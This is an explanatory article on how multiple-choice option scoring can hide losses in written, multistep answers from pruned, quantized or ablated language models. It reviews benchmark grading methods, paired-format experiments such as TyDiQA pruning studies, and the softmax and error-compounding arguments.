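# Why Multiple-Choice Benchmarks Can Hide Damage to Multistep Reasoning

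## How the two kinds of test work and how models get damaged

In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026), He, Sun and colleagues removed eight MLP layers, one of the two main kinds of layer in a language model, from Mistral-7B. The model's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 62.1 to 59.1, while its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written answers, fell from 48.4 to 0.0.

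Developers often alter trained language models, mostly to make them cheaper to run and sometimes to remove knowledge they consider dangerous. To check for damage, they run the model on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) before and after the change. There are two main ways to grade these benchmarks. In option scoring, the grader compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed answers, and the model writes nothing. In open generation, the model writes its answer piece by piece, with no options in the prompt. A model can keep most of its score under option scoring after it has lost the ability to write a correct solution, so a developer who checks only multiple-choice scores may greatly underestimate the damage.

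### How a language model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of tokens, will come next. The computation runs through a stack of blocks, 32 in Mistral-7B. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which transforms the information at each position separately. Both layers add their results to a running list of numbers instead of replacing the list, so a model still runs after someone deletes a layer.

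After the last layer, the model multiplies its hidden state by a matrix to get one raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

p(token i) = exp(logit i) / sum over all tokens j of exp(logit j)

With a vocabulary of only three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

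To generate text, a program uses a rule to choose a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to its probability. Either way, the program adds the chosen token to the input and runs the model again for the next one, so a bad token remains in the input for every later step.

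A grader can also use the model without having it generate text. One run over a text gives the model's predictions at every position, so the grader can feed in a ready-made answer and read off the probability the model assigns to each token.

### One question under four kinds of grading

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020), which introduced MMLU, gives an example with invented units. Four daps equal seven yaps, and five yaps equal three baps. How many daps equal 42 baps? The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30. Solving it takes two conversions, from 42 baps to 70 yaps and then to 40 daps, so the answer is C.

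**Scoring the letters.** The prompt contains the question, the four lettered options, and the word "Answer:". The model runs once, and the grader takes the most probable of the tokens A, B, C and D as the model's choice, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the right answer is C, the letters get 2%, 1%, 4% and 1%, and other tokens share the remaining 92%. The grader marks the item correct, although greedy decoding might well have begun with another token.

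**Scoring the full text of each option.** Here the prompt holds only the question. The grader attaches "28", "21", "40" and "30" to it in turn and computes how probable the model finds each continuation. For an answer of several tokens, this means adding up logarithms, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out:

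log P(answer | prompt) = sum over tokens i of log p(token i | prompt and earlier answer tokens)

Every extra token lowers the sum of log-probabilities, so short options have an advantage. A two-token option with a probability of 0.5 per token has an overall probability of 0.25. A six-token option at 0.7 per token has only 0.12, even though each of its tokens is more likely. Graders therefore often divide the sum by the option's length in tokens, characters or bytes. In a hybrid method, the prompt lists the options without letters, and the grader still scores their full text.

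These forms of option scoring do not give interchangeable results. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on eight benchmarks, scoring either the option letters or the full text of each option separately. On the harder part of the science test ARC, the models averaged 77.8% with letters and 41.5% with full texts. But on HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a story, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with full texts. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, explains part of the difference. Scoring each text separately hides the alternatives, and if the question is which thing has the greatest mass, nobody can judge the option "puppy" without knowing them. Letter scoring has a different weakness, because the model must connect an answer to an arbitrary symbol. Biderman and colleagues found that the older model GPT-NeoX-20B scored 26.6%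 on the same ARC questions with letters, which is about chance, and 38.0% with full texts. A study that reports a drop in "ARC accuracy" after an alteration therefore needs to say which procedure it used.

When a test asks for **written reasoning and then a letter**, the prompt lists the options, but the model writes its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. It might convert baps to yaps, then yaps to daps, and finish with "C". A program searches the text for the final letter. The model has to produce a coherent argument, but the options still help. If its arithmetic gives 41, it can notice that 41 is not on the list and choose 40.

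**Open generation.** The prompt holds only the question, so the model has to produce 40 by itself. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, call this constructed response, a term from education research. This format does not suit every item, since a question that begins "Which of these" makes no sense without the list. The grader also has to accept a right answer in any form, such as "40", "40 daps" or "forty". Most graders use search patterns for this. Biderman and colleagues warn that such patterns can confuse a wrong answer with a right answer in an unexpected form. That matters for damaged models, which may well produce both.

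### Why developers adopted option scoring

Benchmarks use multiple choice mainly because free text is hard to grade, and a fixed list of options avoids that problem. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice for MMLU in 2020 because generated language was "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and had no standard metric. Biderman and colleagues note that the same idea can be expressed in many ways, and that the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models.

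Option scoring also takes little compute. Scoring the option letters takes one run of the model, and scoring the full option texts takes at most one run per option, whereas writing a 150-token solution takes 150 successive steps. The results are repeatable if everyone uses the same prompt and normalization, because the method uses no random sampling. It always yields an answer that a program can grade. Borchmann notes that it doesn't require searching for the answer in a longer text and that it gives meaningful results even for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

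Balepur and colleagues found that multiple choice made up 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. They estimate that users ask the model to judge or compare given answers in at most about 7% of the requests in a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. This mismatch may be tolerable for an undamaged model if models that choose well also tend to write well. But multiple choice can hide the damage in a damaged model because it always produces an answer that can be graded. Even a model that can no longer write a sentence assigns a probability to each of A, B, C and D, and the grader turns those probabilities into a score.

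### What the common benchmarks contain

MMLU has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, each with four options. Graders normally score the option letters. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced ARC, a set of 7,787 school science questions, nearly all with four options. Its Challenge set contains the 2,590 questions that two simple programs, one based on text search and one on word co-occurrence, both got wrong. Researchers score ARC by letter in some papers and by the full text of the options in others. Borchmann reran published evaluations and concluded that several developers, including Meta between Llama 2 and Llama 3, had switched to showing all the options without saying so.

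Each HellaSwag question gives the beginning of a scene or a how-to article and four possible endings. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (*HellaSwag*, 2019) had a language model write the wrong endings and kept those that fooled another model but not people, who answer over 95% of the questions correctly. The usual grading method is full-text scoring with a correction for length.

GPQA also has four options per question. It has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but many studies use only the 198 hardest, a subset called Diamond. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists score 65% on the full set, and skilled people from other fields score 34% after more than half an hour with free use of the web. Although GPQA is a multiple-choice test, models often write out long reasoning before answering, and *Sanity Checks* uses it as a source of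 such reasoning.

On other tests, a model can score only by writing an answer. GSM8K contains about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, with about 1,000 set aside for testing. The grader compares only the final number, so a solution with faulty reasoning can pass. Writing out the steps still helps a lot. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a six-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write the steps, but only 5.2% when trained to give the answer directly. MATH-500 works similarly, with 500 competition problems from the larger MATH dataset, which Cobbe and colleagues describe as significantly more complex than GSM8K.

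*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a programming test of 164 handwritten problems, each with a description of a Python function for the model to complete. The grader runs the code against unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, and the function must pass them all. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of around 500 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words. IFEval measures only whether the model follows these instructions, so a response can pass and still be factually wrong.

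You can't tell from a benchmark's name, then, how someone graded it. GPQA is the clearest case, but *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) also reports ARC-Challenge results both for direct answers and for answers given after written reasoning. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday physical knowledge in over 100 languages, uses option scoring for base models and generated answers for models that can follow instructions. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) graded even MMLU both by generated answers and by two kinds of option scoring.

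### Chance correction and retention

Guessing gives about 25% on a four-option test and close to nothing on GSM8K. Raw scores from the two therefore do not start from the same zero. For a test with k options per question, the chance-corrected score is

(score − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

which makes guessing 0 and a perfect result 1. Mistral-7B's original 62.1% on MMLU becomes (0.621 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 49.5%, and the 59.1% after layer removal becomes 45.5%. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, use the same formula but set any negative result to zero.

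Retention is the altered model's score as a percentage of the original model's score on the same test. Mistral-7B's retention on MMLU is 95.2% using raw scores and 91.9% using chance-corrected scores. The correction makes little difference here, but it can matter a lot when the damage is severe. If the altered model had fallen to pure guessing, its raw retention would still be 40%, even though it would have lost all of the ability that the test measures.

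Correcting for chance removes only the effect of blind guessing. A model may also use hints in the options themselves. On SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues trained the early language model BERT on the four endings alone, without the scene they were meant to continue. BERT chose the right ending 74.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% when it had the scene. Corrected for chance, the score without the scene is still 66.4%.

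### Four ways of altering a model

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained model to save memory and computation. It is based on the observation that many parts of large models seem to contribute little. Some methods set individual weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to zero, for instance two out of every four neighbouring weights. Others remove attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer, or rank whole layers by importance and delete the lowest. Mistral-7B shrank by about a fifth, from 7.1 to 5.7 billion parameters, when He and colleagues removed eight MLP layers.

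Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. Models commonly use 16 bits per weight. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one and stores a scale factor for each group of weights to convert the values back. The weights of a model with 7.1 billion parameters then shrink from about 14 gigabytes to under 4, plus a little for the scale factors, which can make the model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. Some methods also quantize activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it runs. Quantization adds a small rounding error to nearly every weight, whereas pruning makes large changes to some parts of the model and leaves the others alone.

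Unlearning is further training that aims to remove chosen knowledge and leave other abilities intact. Developers may want to remove personal data, copyrighted text or information that could help someone build a weapon. A typical method trains the model to do badly on the unwanted material while also training it on ordinary text to protect everything else. Researchers often check both aims with multiple-choice tests. They use WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, to check the removal, and MMLU to check the abilities that should remain.

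Ablation means switching off one component, such as a layer or a single attention head, to see which abilities depend on it. The operation can be the same as in pruning, and Song and colleagues use the word "pruning" for experiments in which they remove one layer at a time and record the change in accuracy. But engineers prune a model to find parts it can do without, while researchers ablate one to learn what each part does. Both can reach the wrong conclusion if they rely on option scoring alone, because the model may need a layer for writing even if that layer appears idle on a multiple-choice test.

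## Experiments that ask the same question in both formats

When He and colleagues removed eight MLP layers from Mistral-7B, its MMLU score held up while its GSM8K score fell to zero. But the two benchmarks differ in subject as well as format, and school mathematics may be harder for a damaged model than general knowledge. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) pruned mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks called experts. With a quarter of the experts removed, the models kept 92–97% of their multiple-choice accuracy but only 5–65% of their GSM8K scores. The same doubt applies to this result, because the questions again differed along with the format.

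A paired experiment gives a model the same questions in two formats, before and after the model is altered. If one score falls much further than the other, harder questions can't explain the difference.

### Short answers from a pruned model

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed experiment of this kind in *The Benchmark Illusion*. They pruned Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, to 50% sparsity, meaning that they set half of the weights to zero. Their pruning method, Wanda, scores each weight by its size and the strength of the activations it multiplies, then removes the lowest-scoring weights without retraining the model.

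The questions came from TyDiQA, which covers very different languages, with 200 questions per language. Every prompt gave the model a passage followed by a question about it. Wen and colleagues used many languages because a single round of pruning harms performance much more in some languages than in others. Accuracy in open generation fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and by 21.3 in Swahili, so one pruned model provided examples of both mild and severe damage.

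Each question appeared in three formats. In open generation, the model was prompted to answer "in a few words" and wrote up to 32 tokens by greedy decoding. In the second format, the model still wrote its answer, but the prompt listed the right answer along with three wrong ones. The third format used option scoring on the same four answers.

For the main comparison, Wen and colleagues kept only the questions that the original model answered correctly both in open generation and under option scoring. They counted recognition-only errors, where the pruned model still picked the right option but no longer wrote the right answer. These made up 12% of the questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. The pruned model failed few questions in both formats at once, so a developer who looked only at option scoring would have missed most of the new failures.

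The percentages are rough, since each probably rests on about 100 questions. The original model's score of only 46.9% in open generation came from a subset of 100 questions per language. The difference between English and Bengali is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between Russian and Swahili could be.

One of the questions was "When were the Azores discovered?" The original model wrote "Around 1427". The pruned model wrote "the 15th century", and the grader marked it wrong. Under option scoring, the pruned model still chose the right answer, and the first token of that answer ranked third among all possible next tokens.

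The example also shows how strict the grading was. The grader ignored capitals and punctuation but accepted an output only if it contained the reference answer. The pruned model's answer was vague but not false, since 1427 is in the 15th century. If the reference answer begins with "Around", as the original model's answer did, the rank of its first token contains no information about the date. Wen and colleagues report results in the same direction with two other text-matching methods.

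To allow a fair comparison of the three formats, the normalized drop is the loss in accuracy divided by the most the model could have lost before reaching chance. With option scoring, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%. Chance was 25%, so the model lost 3.2 of a possible 65 points, a normalized drop of 0.05. The average normalized drop was 0.21 for open generation and 0.10 when the model wrote its answer after seeing the list of options.

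In option scoring, unlike open generation, the model sees the right answer in a list and doesn't have to write. The middle format separates these two differences by showing the list but still requiring the model to write. Showing the list reduced the normalized drop by 0.11, and removing the writing reduced it by another 0.05. For these short answers, most of the reduction came from showing the list.

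### Evidence that pruning demotes answers

Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning usually lowers the right answer's rank instead of erasing the answer. Their most direct evidence is that, among recognition-only errors, the answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. The median was 17 for questions that the original model had already failed. Greedy decoding picks only the top-ranked token, so a drop from first place to third or fourth is enough to make the model miss the answer.

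They also checked whether a wider search would find the lost answers. They tried beam search, which kept the five most promising partial answers at each step, and separately drew ten random samples. They counted a method as successful if any of its outputs contained the right answer.

| Method | Original model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 46.9% | 37.8% |
| Any of ten samples | 57.0% | 56.3% |

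With beam search, the score fell by 2.9 points, so pruning had little effect on whether the right answer appeared among the ten, although it clearly reduced how often that answer came first. These figures are an upper limit on what a user could get, because reaching them requires knowing which of the ten answers is right. Of the questions each model failed under greedy decoding, ten samples included a right answer for 31.4% with the pruned model and 19.5% with the original.

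The same thing seems to happen when the answer is a computer program rather than a few words. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, pruned six models to 50% sparsity and tested them on HumanEval. The models' scores fell considerably when only the first attempt counted, but fell less when a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts passed.

A single worked example in the prompt also helped. Wen and colleagues found that, with no example, the pruned model was 23.5 points behind the original in Swahili, 14.0 in Russian and 12.5 in Arabic. With one example in the same language as the question, the gaps shrank to 5.5, 3.5 and 1.0. This fits the idea of demotion, but the example may instead have helped by showing the model which language to answer in and how short and precise the answer should be. The instructions were in English for every language, and a model that answered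 a Swahili question in English would usually fail the text match.

The Bengali results fit the theory poorly. Bengali had the highest share of recognition-only errors, yet ten samples recovered only 12% of the pruned model's failures, compared with 59% in Swahili. Adding one example to the prompt narrowed the Bengali gap only from 10.0 to 7.5 points. The recovery figures are an imperfect test because they include questions that the original model also failed, but they suggest that a model can pick the correct answer from a list even when it is unlikely to write that answer. Wen and colleagues accept that more of the loss may be genuine in some languages.

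### Could the list be giving the answer away?

A list of options might help just by showing what kind of answer the grader wants. To test this, Wen and colleagues had the model write answers after seeing lists that left out the right one. Accuracy was 46.9% with no list, 42.2% with only the three wrong answers and 32.1% with four unrelated ones. It was 75.8% when the list included the right answer. The 46.9% matches the original model's open-generation score, so this control apparently used the unpruned model. If so, the results show that lists help only when they contain the answer, but not that this holds equally after pruning.

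The wrong options may also have been too easy to reject. They were answers to other TyDiQA questions in the same language, so a question about a date might come with the names of three people. Wen and colleagues replaced them with the answers that shared the most three-character sequences with the right one. With these options, option-scoring accuracy fell from 85.0% to 82.1% after pruning, about the same drop as before. The overall share of recognition-only errors was 26.5%, compared with 27.2% with the original options.

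With either set of wrong options, a pruned model could still use a simpler shortcut and pick the option that matches the text it has just read. TyDiQA's reference answers are extracts from the passages, and an answer to some other question will rarely appear in the same passage. Because the answers are in the passages, the experiment also tests finding an answer in a text and writing it down more than recalling facts stored in the weights.

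### Where the pattern weakens

The gap depends on the model. Wen and colleagues pruned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found a clear gap only in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions. In the smaller ones, option scoring fell at least as much as open generation, so a multiple-choice test would have shown the damage. Wen and colleagues suggest that larger models may store the same information in several places, so that some of it survives pruning, but they haven't tested this.

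Size can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-3-mini is smaller than Qwen3-8B and had more recognition-only errors (49.6% compared with 28.1%). Mistral-7B had 38.7%. On XQuAD, another multilingual set of reading questions, Qwen3-8B had 31.9%, close to its TyDiQA result.

Changing the sample text that Wanda uses to measure activations did not remove the gap either. When Wen and colleagues replaced English text with a balanced mix of nine languages, scores improved in both formats, but the difference between the raw scores stayed at about 44 points. This is weak evidence, though, because the original model scored 90.0% under option scoring and 46.9% in open generation, so a gap of roughly this size existed before pruning.

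These experiments all involve heavy pruning and answers of a few words, so they don't establish whether a model that misses the first word of a name can still carry out five steps of arithmetic.

### MMLU under three grading protocols

Song and colleagues compared formats on MMLU, which has harder questions and no passage to copy from. They removed one layer at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and graded each damaged model with two forms of option scoring and on its written answers.

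Under both kinds of option scoring, removing a layer lowered accuracy mainly when it was one of the earliest. Most of the other layers looked almost unnecessary. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and deep layers also lowered accuracy substantially. Song and colleagues saw a similar dependence on those layers in GSM8K.

Unlike Wen and colleagues, Song and colleagues report average accuracy for each missing layer and do not follow individual questions, so their results can't show how many wrong written answers were recognition-only errors. They argue that the deeper layers support multistep reasoning and coherence over long texts, but much of MMLU tests factual knowledge. A model that knew the answer but failed to state it in the expected form would show the same drop in accuracy.

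### Multistep arithmetic with and without writing

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the same short multistep arithmetic problems in two formats. All the problems had single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. In one format, the model passed if it gave the correct digit the highest probability immediately after "Answer:". In the other, it wrote a free-form answer and a program extracted the result. They tested the model before pruning, after removing seven layers (a quarter of the total), and after further training on responses written by the original model.

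| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Single digit | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 80% |
| Seven layers removed | 37% | 22% |
| After recovery training | 74% | 59% |

In this experiment, the single-digit format, which required no writing, did reveal the damage. The model scored 16 points lower with written answers than with single-digit answers before pruning and 15 points lower afterwards, so pruning did not widen the gap in raw points. Retention was somewhat lower for written answers, at 28% against 39%, but part of that difference comes from guessing. If guessing among ten digits gives 10% accuracy, chance-corrected retention in the single-digit format is 31%. After recovery training, the two formats had almost the same retention, 77% and 74% without correction for chance.

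This result can be consistent with Wen and colleagues' findings because the prompts differ. The single-digit test requires no writing, but it also offers no list of answers, so the model has to work out the sum before it can favour the right digit. The arithmetic results fit the TyDiQA experiment, where seeing the right answer helped the pruned model more than not having to write did. They also show that errors building up over a long answer can't explain all of the damage. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that pruning had harmed the ability to calculate.

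Their experiment didn't include ordinary option scoring of the same sums, with four answers listed, so it can't show whether a multiple-choice test would have hidden the loss. The sums are also much simpler than GSM8K problems, which require a model to decide what to calculate as well as do the calculation.

### How many failures are only formatting?

A grader that rejects correct answers in an unexpected form exaggerates the loss of reasoning. Shrestha and colleagues read outputs from Mistral-7B with layer 24 removed and found that the model rambled on after a valid answer. The effect of this extra text on the score depends on the grader. Ning and colleagues graded GSM8K in two ways, by taking the number after a set answer marker and by searching the whole output for numbers. Under pruning, the more flexible search could do worse because it sometimes picked up a later, irrelevant number.

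Shrestha and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify the errors in 100 wrong GSM8K solutions from the original Qwen model and 100 from the pruned model after recovery training. Formatting and extraction failures made up 18 of the original model's errors and 6 of the pruned model's. Logic errors barely changed, at 67 and 66, while purely arithmetic errors rose from 14 to 23.

These shares can mislead because the pruned model made far more errors. The original model solved 89.4% of the problems, and the recovered one solved 29.4%. Multiplying each share by that model's error rate gives the approximate number of failures per 100 problems.

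| Kind of failure | Original | Pruned and retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 7 | 47 |
| Arithmetic only | 1.5 | 16 |
| Both | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Formatting or extraction | 2 | 4 |

Formatting failures roughly doubled, but they account for only about 2 of the 60 points the model lost. Most of the loss came from faulty logic, even though the share of logic errors hardly changed. The audited model had already had recovery training, which probably repaired many formatting problems. Freshly pruned models, which Wen and colleagues tested, may well have more of them.

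### A benchmark where the gap runs the other way

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and models can answer them either by multiple choice or in writing. In *ACE-Compression*, pruning hurt models' ability to pick the single true option more than it hurt their written answers. But the study graded the written answers with BLEURT, a trained program that measures how closely a text resembles reference answers. Ning and colleagues warn that the pruned models may only have drifted towards text that BLEURT scores highly.

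In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) tested quantized models on the same benchmark, with GPT-4o judging the written answers. Quantizing LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct to 4 bits with AWQ, a common method, changed little in either format. Accuracy in choosing the single best option fell from 38.6% to 36.5%, and the share of truthful written answers fell from 60.1% to 59.6%. One 2-bit version scored 30.6% on multiple choice and 56.2% on written answers, a larger drop in multiple choice.

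However, truthfulness is an odd measure of lost ability, because a model can avoid falsehoods by saying very little. GPT-4o rated only 27.5% of the original model's answers as informative, compared with 44.2% for another 2-bit version, whose multiple-choice accuracy dropped to 31.9%. Fu and colleagues also calculate an overall score for written answers by multiplying the truthful share by the informative share. The 2-bit model scored 26.4%, higher than the original's 16.5%.

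## Why choosing an option survives errors that break a written answer

Wen and colleagues found that when the correct token drops a few places in the ranking of next tokens, this can spoil a written answer while the model still picks the right option. Researchers have offered four explanations: an option has few competitors, the softmax function magnifies small errors, a long answer gives errors many chances to occur, and writing depends on parts of the model that choosing doesn't need. Several can be true at once.

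### Few competitors and wide leads

Suppose a model is partway through a written solution, and its two most probable next tokens have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35. Under softmax, the difference between two tokens' logits is the log of the ratio of their probabilities, so the first token leads by ln(0.40/0.35), or about 0.13 logits. If damage raises the second token's logit by 0.14 relative to the first, greedy decoding writes the second token instead. Now suppose the model is answering a multiple-choice question, and before the damage the right letter leads the second most probable letter by 2 logits, which makes it about 7.4 times as probable. The same relative shift of 0.14 leaves a lead of 1.86, so the grader records the same answer as it did before the damage.

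The exact condition for a changed choice appears in a study by Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*. If z is a token's original logit and Δz is the change to it, the model's top choice changes when, for some other token v,

Δz(v) − Δz(leader) > z(leader) − z(v)

To overtake the leading token, another token v must gain on it by more than the original lead. In letter scoring, v can only be one of the other three letters, but in writing it can be any other token in a vocabulary of up to 152,000.

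Near-ties like the one in the example occur in practice. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared runs of the same model on the same prompt with different hardware settings, which change only how the computer rounds its sums. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Rounding alone had erased a lead of 0.125 logits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports the same median lead at tokens that changed when a different number of prompts were processed together. Zeroing half of a model's weights changes its logits far more than rounding does.

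The number of alternatives to the right answer probably matters less than the size of its lead over them. Du and colleagues ran models in two 16-bit number formats that round differently, and only 41% of TinyLlama's GSM8K solutions were identical in both. When they recalculated the logits more precisely wherever the top tokens were nearly tied, agreement rose to 63%. Correcting only the top two tokens worked as well as correcting the whole vocabulary. After pruning, more than two tokens may be close to the top. But in Wen and colleagues' experiment, showing the options also protected written answers. Listing the options doesn't remove any tokens from the vocabulary, so it presumably helps by widening the right answer's lead.

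If so, option scoring should also break easily when the right option scores only slightly higher than the next best one. There is little evidence for this yet, since harder wrong options didn't noticeably increase the damage from pruning in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

A more serious problem is that near-ties explain why a small shift can change the text, but not why the new text is wrong. A changed token isn't necessarily a mistake. Although 59% of TinyLlama's solutions differed between the two formats, 58% of all the solutions ended in the same number. With Qwen2.5-3B on HumanEval, only 26.2% of the programs were identical, yet 97.6% had the same test outcome. On 100 GSM8K questions, Qwen2.5-3B solved 27 in one format and 28 in the other, including nine it solved only in the first and ten only in the second. Rounding errors changed which questions the model got right but hardly changed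 how many. To bring a score down from 48% to zero, damage must consistently push the model towards worse tokens.

### What softmax does to a small error

He et al. attribute the problem to the softmax step. They treat pruning as a shift Δz in the logits z. The original probabilities are p = softmax(z/T), and the pruned model's are q = softmax((z + Δz)/T). The temperature T sharpens the probabilities when it is below 1 and flattens them when it is above 1.

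To measure how far q is from p, they use the KL divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over tokens drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The derivation starts from the fact that each new probability is the old one multiplied by a factor for its shift, then rescaled so that the total is still 1:

q(i) = p(i) · exp(Δz(i)/T) / E[exp(Δz/T)]

Here E means the average over the vocabulary, weighted by p. Dividing p(i) by q(i) and taking the logarithm gives

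log(p(i)/q(i)) = log E[exp(Δz/T)] − Δz(i)/T

Averaging this over p gives an exact expression for the divergence:

KL(p‖q) = log E[exp(Δz/T)] − E[Δz]/T

When the shifts are small, the logarithm on the right is close to the mean of Δz/T plus half its variance:

log E[exp(Δz/T)] ≈ E[Δz]/T + Var(Δz)/(2T²)

The two means cancel, which leaves

KL(p‖q) ≈ Var(Δz)/(2T²)

A shift that raises every logit equally has zero variance and does no harm. Because the variance is weighted by p, shifts in the logits of probable tokens count for much more than shifts in those of improbable ones.

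The result for cosine similarity has the same form. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers and equals 1 when they point the same way. To first order, each probability changes by p(i) · (Δz(i) − E[Δz])/T. Putting this into a second-order expansion of the cosine gives

1 − cos(p, q) ≈ Var_r(Δz)/(2T²), with weights r(i) = p(i)² / sum of all p(j)²

The squared weights make the most probable tokens count even more. For the raw logits, the corresponding formula is

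1 − cos(z, z + Δz) ≈ |Δz⊥|² / (2|z|²)

where Δz⊥ is the part of the shift at right angles to z. This formula divides the shift by the squared length of the entire logit vector, which has one entry per token in the vocabulary. A shift of 0.2 in one logit barely changes that vector's direction, although it could easily decide which token comes next. High similarity between logits is therefore no guarantee that a model will write the same text.

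He and colleagues tested the formulas on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each generation step, they removed one layer and compared the result with the original. Hidden states and logits stayed very similar except at the first and last layers, while probabilities varied widely. The formulas tracked the measured values closely. However, they got probabilities in the middle of the network by applying the model's final output matrix to hidden states from earlier layers, and the model never uses those distributions to choose a token.

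They also removed eight attention layers at once and gave the original and pruned models the same word problem. The outputs were similar at the first token and then diverged sharply. Part of this divergence comes from the changed weights, and part from each model continuing a different text by then. Two undamaged models would also diverge if their answers began with different words.

Softmax can't by itself change a greedy choice, because the token with the highest logit always gets the highest probability. Du and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying the logits by a constant, which had no effect on their results. Halving the temperature quadruples the divergence estimated by He and colleagues' formula but doesn't change any greedy choice.

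KL divergence is only loosely connected to whether the greedy choice changes. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, raising the second token's logit by 0.2 changes the greedy choice, with a KL divergence of only 0.005. Raising the first token's logit by 1 instead gives a divergence of 0.12, about 27 times as large, but the model writes the same token as before.

The formulas are more useful for random sampling, where any shift in the probabilities changes how often the model writes each token. They also show why engineers shouldn't judge a pruned model by how similar its hidden states are to the original's. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed half the layers from three models. Multiple-choice accuracy collapsed even though the hidden states stayed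 closely aligned with the originals by a different similarity measure.

### Option letters in the tail

He and colleagues also report that the letters A to D were usually not among the most probable next tokens on their multiple-choice prompts. The letters were in the tail of the distribution, where pruning changed the probabilities less, and the highest-scoring letter often stayed the same.

Being in the tail does not protect the order of the letters, though. An improbable token's probability can change only slightly in absolute terms, but grading depends only on which letter is ahead. If A has a probability of 0.02% and B has 0.01%, A leads by 0.69 logits. A relative shift of 0.7 logits in B's favor would reverse the answer while changing each probability by about a hundredth of a percentage point or less. The letters' log-probabilities are better evidence because they show the leads directly,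 and they followed a similar pattern before and after pruning.

The prompt format may also have put the answer letters in the low-probability tail. The four examples that He and colleagues print all end with the last option, such as "D) Saturn", with no "Answer:" after it. A letter is an unlikely continuation there, regardless of the model's knowledge. Benchmark prompts that end with "Answer:" should make the letters far more probable, so the finding may not apply to ordinary MMLU scoring.

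### Errors over many steps

If a model gets each step of a solution right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability p^n. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.98, accuracy on a single step drops by one percentage point, but the chance of getting 100 steps right drops by about 23 points, from 36.6% to 13.3%.

Option scoring avoids this because the model never has to continue from its own output. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) shows that if an alteration changes each token's log-probability by at most ε, the score of an option with L tokens changes by at most Lε, so an option that leads by more than 2Lε stays ahead. When the model writes its own answer, the comparison holds only until the first token where the original and altered models differ, because after that they are working from different inputs.

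Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged p^n to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

The chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps when p is 0.99, and at 35 steps when p is 0.98.

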